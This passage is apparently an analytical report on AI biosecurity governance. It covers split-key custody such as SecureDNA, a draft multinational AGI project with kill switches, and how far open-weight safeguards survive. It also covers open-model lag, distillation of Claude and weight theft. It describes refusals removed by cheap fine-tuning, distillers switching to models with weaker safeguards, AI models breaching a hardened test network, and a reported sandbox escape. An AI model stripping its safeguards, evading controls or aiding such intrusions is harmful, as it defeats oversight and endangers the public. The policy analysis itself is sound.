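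Cloud companies already rent out computers with enclaves, and some NVIDIA AI chips support them. Using an enclave to give several independent organisations a veto over a leading AI model is still mainly a proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues include confidential computing among the controls for their top two levels of pathogen data, but note that few academic researchers have the special hardware and that it adds cost and complexity. The key holders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found security flaws in several generations of enclaves. If all the key holders rely on the same make of chip, one flaw could undo the protection for all of them.

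### Screening DNA orders with a divided key

SecureDNA, a system for checking orders for synthetic DNA, has used a split key since late 2022. A company that makes DNA wants to know whether an order contains part of a dangerous organism. Its customers don't want to reveal their designs, which may be trade secrets, and SecureDNA doesn't want to publish its full list of hazards. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe how it compares the two without revealing either:

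1. The DNA maker's computer disguises the ordered sequence with a random number and sends the result to several keyservers.
2. Each keyserver applies its own share of a secret key and sends back the result. It never sees the real sequence.
3. The DNA maker's computer combines the results and removes the disguise. This leaves a scrambled version of the sequence that nobody could have produced without enough keyservers.
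4. The computer sends the scrambled sequence to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has scrambled with the same key. The database replies whether there is a match.

The system can answer a query without ever assembling the key, whereas Shamir's signing machine assembles it briefly. The system turns a sequence into a number *M* and scrambles it by raising it to the power of the key. Each keyserver raises a disguised version of *M* to the power of its own share of the key, and the DNA maker can combine the results without learning the key.

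SecureDNA also allows exceptions. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a listed sequence, so a biosafety officer can give the laboratory a digital permit for particular sequences. To order them, the laboratory needs both the permit and a one-time code from a security device. This is a modest form of shared custody, because neither the laboratory nor the DNA maker can grant the exception alone.

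Alan Sherman and his colleagues, mostly computer scientists at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, judged that SecureDNA's system protects the secrecy of customers' orders well, but they were less convinced by its other protections. They found a weakness in how its computers confirmed each other's identity, which SecureDNA has since fixed by changing about five lines of code. Other researchers had already proved that the underlying cryptography was sound, so the case shows that a system with a reliable threshold scheme can still have a flaw elsewhere.

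The division of power is also incomplete. The SecureDNA Foundation, which runs the system, generates the key before splitting it, issues the main digital certificates and distributes the software. Sherman and colleagues call it the "singular root of trust". Taking over one keyserver would not give an attacker the key, but an attacker who took over the Foundation might be able to replace the key, the certificates and the software. Shamir's scheme has the same weak point, because somebody has to know the secret to split it. Cryptographers have since developed ways for several parties to generate a key together without anyone ever having all of it, which would remove part of the dependence on the Foundation.

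The split key cannot help when a company does not screen its orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that uptake of screening is uneven around the world, and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. SecureDNA's developers seem well aware of this. Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the team cared most about adoption, and so about keeping customers' orders private, because a DNA maker might not use a system it thought exposed trade secrets.

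SecureDNA is still the best evidence that shared custody can work in practice. But its task is simpler than controlling an AI model, because it only has to perform one narrow check on each order. Running a large model with divided keys or weights requires far more computation, and nobody has shown that several independent organisations can do this efficiently for a leading model.

### Leaving the data or the model in pieces

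In federated learning, a coordinator sends a model to several institutions, and each one trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages those changes, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. Google has used this method for years to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards without collecting everything people type.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest it for detecting misuse of pathogen data rather than for training biological models. A single institution may see too few suspicious downloads to learn what they look like, but several could learn from each other's cases. They would still have to trust one another, use compatible systems and agree on how to supervise the result.

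In federated training, each institution controls its own data and can stop contributing. However, if every institution receives a copy of the finished model, any of them can misuse or leak it. To share custody of the model, the participants would still have to keep the finished weights in an enclave or encrypt them under a split key. They might also need to hide each institution's weight updates from the coordinator, because these can reveal something about the institution's data.

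Another approach is to divide the model itself. A large language model processes text in a series of layers, so one computer can hold the first few layers and pass its results to another that holds the next few. Petals, an open-source project launched in 2022, let volunteers run large models this way over the internet. It was built to pool the power of ordinary computers, and the models' weights were already public. Some researchers now want to train models in pieces from the start, so that no participant ever has all the weights. This is still experimental, and sending results between distant computers is slow.

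Pieces of a model, like pieces of a dataset, are more useful to a thief than shares of a key, because half of a model's layers contain half of the expensive training work. A model that is simply divided into pieces also becomes unusable if one piece is lost, so the organisers have to keep duplicates, and each duplicate makes it easier for someone to collect a full set. A single owner might also take part through many computers and end up with most of the model.

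If thousands of volunteers hold the pieces of a model, with many duplicates of each, the model is hard to steal. It is also hard to switch off, because the remaining volunteers can keep running it after any small group leaves. That may appeal to someone who fears government censorship, but it is a bad feature in a model that turns out to be dangerous, unless the designers also give a defined group the power to stop it.

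### An AI project governed by several states

The most ambitious proposal would apply shared custody to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for a project owned by several countries. No government has adopted the treaty, and its author describes it as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong, but it is useful, mainly because it is specific enough to examine.

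The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its approval. The plan would therefore concentrate AI development in one project but divide authority over it among the members.

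The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its weights or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to all nine founders, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with more notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this.

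Under the voting rule, the United States could veto any major decision, because the other countries could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. But under the encryption rule, if each founder held one share, any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without American consent. Shamir's method could fix this by giving some people more shares than others. If the United States held four shares, the other founders held one each, and decryption required nine, the other eight could not decrypt the weights by themselves, and the United States would still need five partners.

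Forethought sees several advantages in a joint AI project by several governments over one run by the US government alone. No single country would control the most powerful AI, and the members might have a large enough lead over others to slow down when a model looked dangerous. They would also have reasons to insist on checks against each other. But a joint project could be slow and bureaucratic, and more people would have access to its secrets. It would also concentrate more power in one organisation than a system of regulated private companies would.

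The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that governments created in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. But Intelsat's members shared all their technical information. One reply in an online discussion of the paper suggests that an AGI project should instead give its founders encrypted pieces of the weights, not full copies. A country with a satellite's design would still need years to build the satellite, whereas a country with a full set of weights could run the model straight away.

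The hardest problem is where the computers would be. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and a working model's weights would have to be decrypted inside them. If an American government seized those buildings, the other founders could refuse to decrypt any more models, but they could not control the one already running. Enclaves might make its weights harder to extract, but a government that controlled the building, the staff and the power supply would have plenty of time to try.

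Forethought recognises this danger and proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use to shut down the data centres. If any leader could use them alone, the project would be easy to stop and hard to start, which is sensible if a running model is dangerous, but one government could also threaten to shut everything down over an unrelated dispute. If several leaders had to agree, a fast takeover might succeed before they reached agreement. Engineers would also have to ensure that American technicians could not disconnect the switches.

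The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a variation credited in the notes to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the project's chips and could destroy those chips if others broke the agreement. Because no other country could disable American chips, the United States would find this easier to accept, and it would also still have a working model after a dispute, though with less computing power.

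The other founders would have some influence through the chip supply chain, independent of encryption or votes. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essentials for the industry. These countries could threaten to stop selling to the United States if it took over the project. That threat might well deter a government planning years ahead, but it would do much less to stop one that already had the chips it needed and believed it was months away from a decisive lead.

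The author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and that companies will solve the alignment problem for ordinary commercial reasons. If both prove true, there is less reason to accept the delays and concentration of power that the project would bring.

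## Do safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

Releasing a dangerous model's weights may do great harm if its safeguards stop working after someone downloads it, but little if they keep working. A host's filters and account bans operate on the host's computers, so a downloaded model has only the protection that its developer built into the weights. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, leave hazardous material out of its training data, or design it so that hazardous knowledge sits in a part they can remove before publication.

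### Training a model to refuse

Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests late in the training process, after the model has learned from a large part of the internet, including a lot of biology. The knowledge behind the refused answers is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that called this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that fine-tuning rarely alters.

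RAND, an American research institute, recently evaluated several open-weight models for biological risk and tested how easily someone could remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says in an interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable groups could do it.

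Guerra does not name the models or describe the tests in the interview, so it is hard to judge how close the models' capabilities were. Another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many standard biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress shows up mainly on the hardest tasks. Two models could therefore get similar scores on an easy test even if one is much more capable.

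Earlier research supports the finding that the safeguards were easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed previous attempts to make safeguards resist tampering, and report that others could consistently undo them with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. However, CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports that models often perform worse after their refusals are removed.

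Some open-weight models rarely refuse dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 open and closed models on biology questions that they should decline to answer for the general public, in which the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points.

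Refusals in an open-weight model probably still stop someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse and would not bother to alter the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore goes slightly too far when he says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on these models are "effectively meaningless". But the case against open release is mainly about people willing to spend months on an attack, and a refusal that is easy to remove will not delay them for long.

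Guerra points out that hosted models can also be manipulated, but a host at least has a chance to notice the attempt and fix the weakness.

### Judging a model without its safeguards

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should ask how dangerous it would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as it could in dangerous fields, then tested it.

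*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) found that the altered version of gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. On biology tests, it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models already available. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get.

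This is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's staff had limited time, while anyone who downloads the weights can work on them for years, with better tools than existed when the company ran its tests.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it compared the altered model with its "High" level.

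Few developers test their open-weight models thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing standards they propose, and most met none.

### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Someone who removes a model's refusals can extract hazardous information the model learned in training. Removing that information from the training data would leave less to extract. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

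The researchers first compiled a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed every such document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A gentler version, applied to the last stage of training, used a small AI model to recheck the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strict filter removed nearly twice as many documents from that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

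The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, and the models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best alternative safeguards, which a developer adds after the main training, failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

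Filtering also remained effective when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing more about biological threats, but the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own records could therefore accidentally weaken safeguards that were added after training.

These are good results, but they only show that filtering withstands a small amount of further training. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two AI chips and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. The experiment did not test how well the models would resist a well-funded group that kept training them for months.

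The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to match the best models of that size. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, which are a weak test of whether a model could help someone carry out a project. Even knowledge was difficult to measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had to remove many questions and change the format of others to get a more reliable result.

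Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard to answer unaided but trivial after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well, much like models trained on the unfiltered data. One of the safeguards added after training helped because it disrupted the model's ability to use the summary. But none of the safeguards they tested, alone or combined, held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the information.

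O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. This is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about a stronger model that could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine the findings of twenty papers. These questions did not test either ability.

The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make it harder to teach them the truth later. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

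### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers of biological models have tried the same approach, excluding virus data from the training of ESM3 and Evo 2. This left both models weaker on virus tasks, as the developers intended, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite the exclusions as evidence for data controls.

In 2025 James Black and other members of Bloomfield's team tested how durable the Evo 2 exclusion was. They trained the published model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The altered model became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape the immune system.

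The recovery was only partial, and Chan and colleagues describe the altered model's ability to identify such variants as modest. Predicting which existing variants evade immunity is also easier than designing a new virus that does. But data from just 110 viruses, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training data, still undid some of the protection.

A second group, including Scale AI, Princeton University and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found the protection even weaker. Scale AI reports that less than an hour of further training on related viruses, using a single AI chip, restored Evo 2's ability on the type its developers had excluded. The researchers also found that the model's internal layers held information useful for dangerous predictions before any further training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* concludes that excluded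 knowledge may persist in a model even when it does not show in the model's answers.

It is not clear why exclusion held up so much better in the text models. The experiments used different models and different measures of success, so the exact size of the gap is not very informative. One plausible reason is that viruses share much with the organisms they infect. They use the same genetic code, and their proteins have to work inside the same cells, so a model trained on animals and plants has already learned much of what it needs to model their viruses. A text model trained on history and chemistry has learned less that applies to specialised virology.

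The second group's result also makes it harder to decide what to exclude. If a model can learn about a dangerous virus from its harmless relatives, a developer has to leave out the relatives too, and the model becomes less useful to people who study them.

### Putting hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Excluding hazardous documents from training makes a model less useful to legitimate specialists, because a vaccine laboratory may need the knowledge that the developer left out. The developer could train a second, complete model for them, but that would be expensive. A separable design is meant to produce both models from one round of training. The developer trains the model so that most of what it learns from hazardous documents goes into a separate set of weights. The developer can then remove that set before publishing the rest, and keep the complete model on its own computers for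 vetted users.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, on "modular training strategies". He said such methods may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer. He gave no results, and he cited the research as a reason to keep testing open models rather than as a solution.

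The design works only if the hazardous knowledge stays in its own part of the model, because removing that part leaves behind any that has spread to the rest. Knowledge about viruses is closely tied to ordinary biology, and the Evo 2 results suggest that a model can learn some of it from material nobody would think to label as hazardous.

Even if separation removes all of a model's hazardous knowledge, people can give the model the missing information or train it further, much as they could with a model that never had that knowledge. A separable design could make exclusion cheaper and more convenient, but it seems unlikely to make the published model safer than thorough exclusion would.

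The removed part would also need careful protection. Someone who stole it could probably add it back to any downloaded copy of the model, and the developer could not recall those copies. Only a few approved users would need it, though, so the split keys described in the previous section could work well for protecting it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler way to get a similar result with a hosted model. The host trains the model without hazardous material and keeps that material in a separate library, which the model can consult only for trusted users. This takes advantage of the weakness they found in filtering, that a model can still use information it wasn't trained on. Anyone who published the model would have to keep the library private.

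### Open models depend on closed data

Excluding data from an open-weight model's training protects the model only while that data stays hard to get. The genomes Black's team used were already public, and anyone can download Evo 2. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that, in those circumstances, leaving data out slows or deters people but does not stop them.

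Much of the delay arises because retraining a biological model has usually taken experience in computational biology. GovAI warns that AI coding assistants now do more of this work for people who lack that experience. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes the same point about text models. Once an AI assistant can do the engineering, a safeguard mainly raises the cost of removing it, which is still low.

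Text models have an additional problem, because much of what a developer would want to exclude from the training data is in published scientific papers, which no custodian can withdraw. Filtering may still be worthwhile, since its drawbacks are small, it slows misuse, and its effects survive ordinary adaptation of the model. But it cannot stop a determined person from finding the material and giving it to the model.

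Unlike public model weights, functional pathogen data can still be restricted, because much of it does not exist yet. Someone who downloads an open biological model cannot train it on data they cannot get. For this reason, supporters of graded access think academic groups could keep publishing their models if custodians controlled the data. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers might then be able to use simpler built-in safeguards.

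Restricting a few datasets instead of hundreds of models is attractive, but it makes the safety of every published model depend on data custodians whom the models' developers do not control. If a laboratory lost control of a large set of functional data, or another country published a similar one, people could use it to retrain models they had downloaded years earlier, so a model that was safe when it was published might not remain safe.

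A developer that relies on closed data should therefore test the model as it stands and also consider what it could do if someone trained it on data likely to become available over the next few years. OpenAI's worst-case test is a useful example, although it could use only the data its staff had at the time.

Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make a model that truly resists tampering. The layered strategy that RAND (2026) published in August therefore includes built-in safeguards for open models as only one part of a set of nine measures, some of which will take years to build.

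### What each kind of data contributes

The plan to keep models open and functional data closed works only if a model needs functional data to become dangerous. Some models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces and spreads) from sequences alone, which is evidence against this. Black's experiment is further evidence, since the altered model got better at predicting immune escape after training on more genomes. Those genomes are public, so if sequences are enough for the most dangerous tasks, protecting functional data will do little to make open models safe.

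The evidence so far does not show that safeguards are enough once a model's weights are public. Models can learn something about how a virus behaves from the mutations that survive in nature, because changes that harm the virus tend to die out. That may not help much with mutations that have never occurred naturally, so laboratory measurements should be most useful for those. However, nobody seems to have tested how much these measurements add to the capabilities that worry biosecurity specialists most.

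Researchers could find out by training a model with and without functional data. The most informative version would train four copies of one model, with the same size and the same amount of computing. One copy would get neither viral sequences nor functional data, one only the sequences, one only the functional data, and one both. Researchers would then test all four on the same viruses, none of which were in the training data.

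| Result | What it would mean for open models |
|---|---|
| Sequences alone do nearly as well as both together | Restricting functional data gives little protection, because the sequences are already public |
| Only the copy with both does well | Functional data is worth restricting, even though the sequences are public |
| Functional data alone does nearly as well as both | Functional data is worth restricting, and leaving sequences out of training gives little protection if it leaks |
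| No copy does well | Neither kind of data is yet enough at this size, so the test needs repeating as models grow |

The copy trained only on functional data would be hard to make, because measurements of a mutation's effects usually come with the mutated sequence. Researchers could reduce this problem by using measurements from only a few viruses, but they could not eliminate it. They would also have to repeat the test with larger models, since a large model may learn things from sequences that a small one cannot.

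They should then train the copies that lacked some of the data on increasing amounts of it, and record how quickly the missing abilities return. If a thousand measurements restore most of the ability, custodians have to protect even small datasets. If it takes ten million, they can leave most small studies open and concentrate on protecting the few projects that produce data on that scale.

Researchers could begin with viruses that infect bacteria, which would be much safer. But the case for restricting functional data rests on how hard it is to predict from a virus's genome how it will behave in a human body. A bacterium is far simpler than a human body, so even if sequences were enough to predict how bacterial viruses behave, they might not be enough for human ones.

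## Can a few holders keep a capability to themselves?

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap, so a developer that wants to keep a dangerous capability from attackers has to keep the weights private. Some legitimate users then can't use the capability, and a few companies gain power over everyone else. Both harms are for nothing if the capability soon reaches the public anyway. Rivals may develop it themselves, distil it from a hosted model's answers or steal the weights, and a company in another country may lawfully publish an equally capable model.

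### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model and worked out how long ago the leading closed models had reached a similar level. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

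The estimated lag depends on what counts as a similar level. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates, which is a lenient standard. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release everything they have.

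*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, makes a similar comparison for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

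Barry gives a more recent estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking. He estimates that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. None of these figures measures how much models help with biological weapons, where the lag could be quite different.

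The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Three months earlier, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps.

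### What a few months buy

The main benefit of the lag is time to prepare for capabilities like those in a recent AISI test. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

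The test was easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the test was much harder than AISI's earlier ones, and the models had to invent some of their techniques.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people will first be able to download one with similar abilities between about January and April 2027. A software company that can fix its products in a few weeks has enough time to do so before then. A hospital that began replacing its old equipment in September and needs a year to finish would be exposed for five to eight months after the open-weight model's release.

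Each new capability stays with the leading companies for some months and then spreads, so at any moment they have only their most recent progress to themselves. Keeping weights private can therefore be worthwhile if people can fix the danger within months. It helps much less against a danger with no foreseeable defence, unless the holders can also make the delay longer.

### Rivals who build their own

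Catching up with a capability usually takes fewer resources than reaching it first. Epoch AI gives similar scores to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January. It estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, but it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

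A company cannot sell a capability without revealing that it exists, so later developers know the goal is achievable. They can also read published research and hire people who worked on earlier models. Secrecy about methods slows them down, but it does not hide what is possible. Restrictions on chips have not stopped them from following. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company produced in January 2025 despite American limits on the chips it could buy. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled the leading closed models at a fraction of their cost.

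A follower may also have learned directly from the leader's model. If so, some of what looks like independent development is distillation, which the leader might be able to slow down.

### Distillation

Distillation needs only a large number of the model's answers, which a company that sells access to its model has to provide to somebody. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, described earlier for its biological cases, says that seven Chinese developers had distilled Claude without permission since February. They mostly reached it through networks of fake accounts and through resellers, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The company gives counts for five of them:

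| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

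The other two developers were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training.

Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the developers with high confidence, but outsiders cannot examine the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, since it has asked the US government to act against distillation. If the attributions are right, the counts are good evidence of effort, but they don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

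The most informative case is Zhipu's attempt to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results, so the researchers switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. Good safeguards can evidently make a model's abilities hard to distil. But every company with a comparable model needs them, or distillers will use the model with the weakest safeguards.

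Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Restricting access is probably the surest protection against distillation, but it deprives most legitimate users of the model. Blocking answers on dangerous subjects may not be enough. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It describes this research only briefly, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect is large, a custodian would have to protect the model's general reasoning as well as its answers about viruses.

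### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights on 27 July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also claimed that Moonshot had built a platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection, and had obtained servers with NVIDIA's newest chips. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed with the official account.

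Moonshot went ahead and released the weights, as The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* confirms. As of August, the company had not responded to the allegations, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. The Chinese government had dismissed similar earlier claims as groundless.

Some people doubted that Moonshot had enough time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？ 米高官が主張* (2026) gives Fable 5's release date as 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot presented K3. Customers had also used Fable 5 in June, before the American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw it, so the July date slightly overstates the difficulty. Moonshot might also have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training, but it would still have had to work quickly.

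There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But those answers could reflect an older Claude model, or Claude conversations posted online. Anthropic's report fits the first explanation. It says that most requests Moonshot passed on in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and its account of Moonshot's campaign mentions neither Fable 5 nor K3.

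Moonshot therefore seems likely to have trained models on Claude's answers. The public evidence does not show that it distilled K3 from Fable 5, or how much of K3's performance comes from distillation of any kind. The amount matters for central custody because American companies could lengthen their lead by protecting their models' answers better if distillation explains most of K3's performance, but would gain little if Moonshot would have reached nearly the same level anyway.

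### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, without having to train anything. No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its current model's weights in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company might never notice the theft, or it might prefer not to disclose it.

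The best-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither model was especially dangerous, but both cases show the risk of sending full copies to vetted users.

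The size of a model's weights offers only a little protection against theft. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anthropic's report describes criminals who used Claude while breaking into companies and copied more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. AI developers guard their weights far more carefully than most companies guard customer records. They can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which makes theft slower and easier to notice.

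AI may be making it harder for a few holders to keep a capability to themselves. In the AISI test, the models' target was the part of the network where a real company might keep its research. If similar models can break into real companies, the developers of the most capable models will need to protect themselves against their own products and their competitors'.

### Publication in another country

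A custodian's precautions do not bind a developer in another country. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay was responsible, but the company chose its length itself, and two weeks gives others very little time to prepare.

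Restrictions in one country can also make a foreign open-weight model more attractive. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Fable 5 and advertised that anyone could use it across borders, according to Lawfare, which calls the release the market's reply. Z.ai cannot have trained the model in a day, so the order did not create the capability, but customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 could use GLM-5.2 instead.

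American companies can keep a capability private only until a foreign developer with the same capability publishes its model. China's proposed export licences for its most capable models could change this, if the government adopts them and then refuses some releases.

### Weights compared with nuclear material

The scarcity of nuclear material has helped governments limit nuclear weapons to a few states. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

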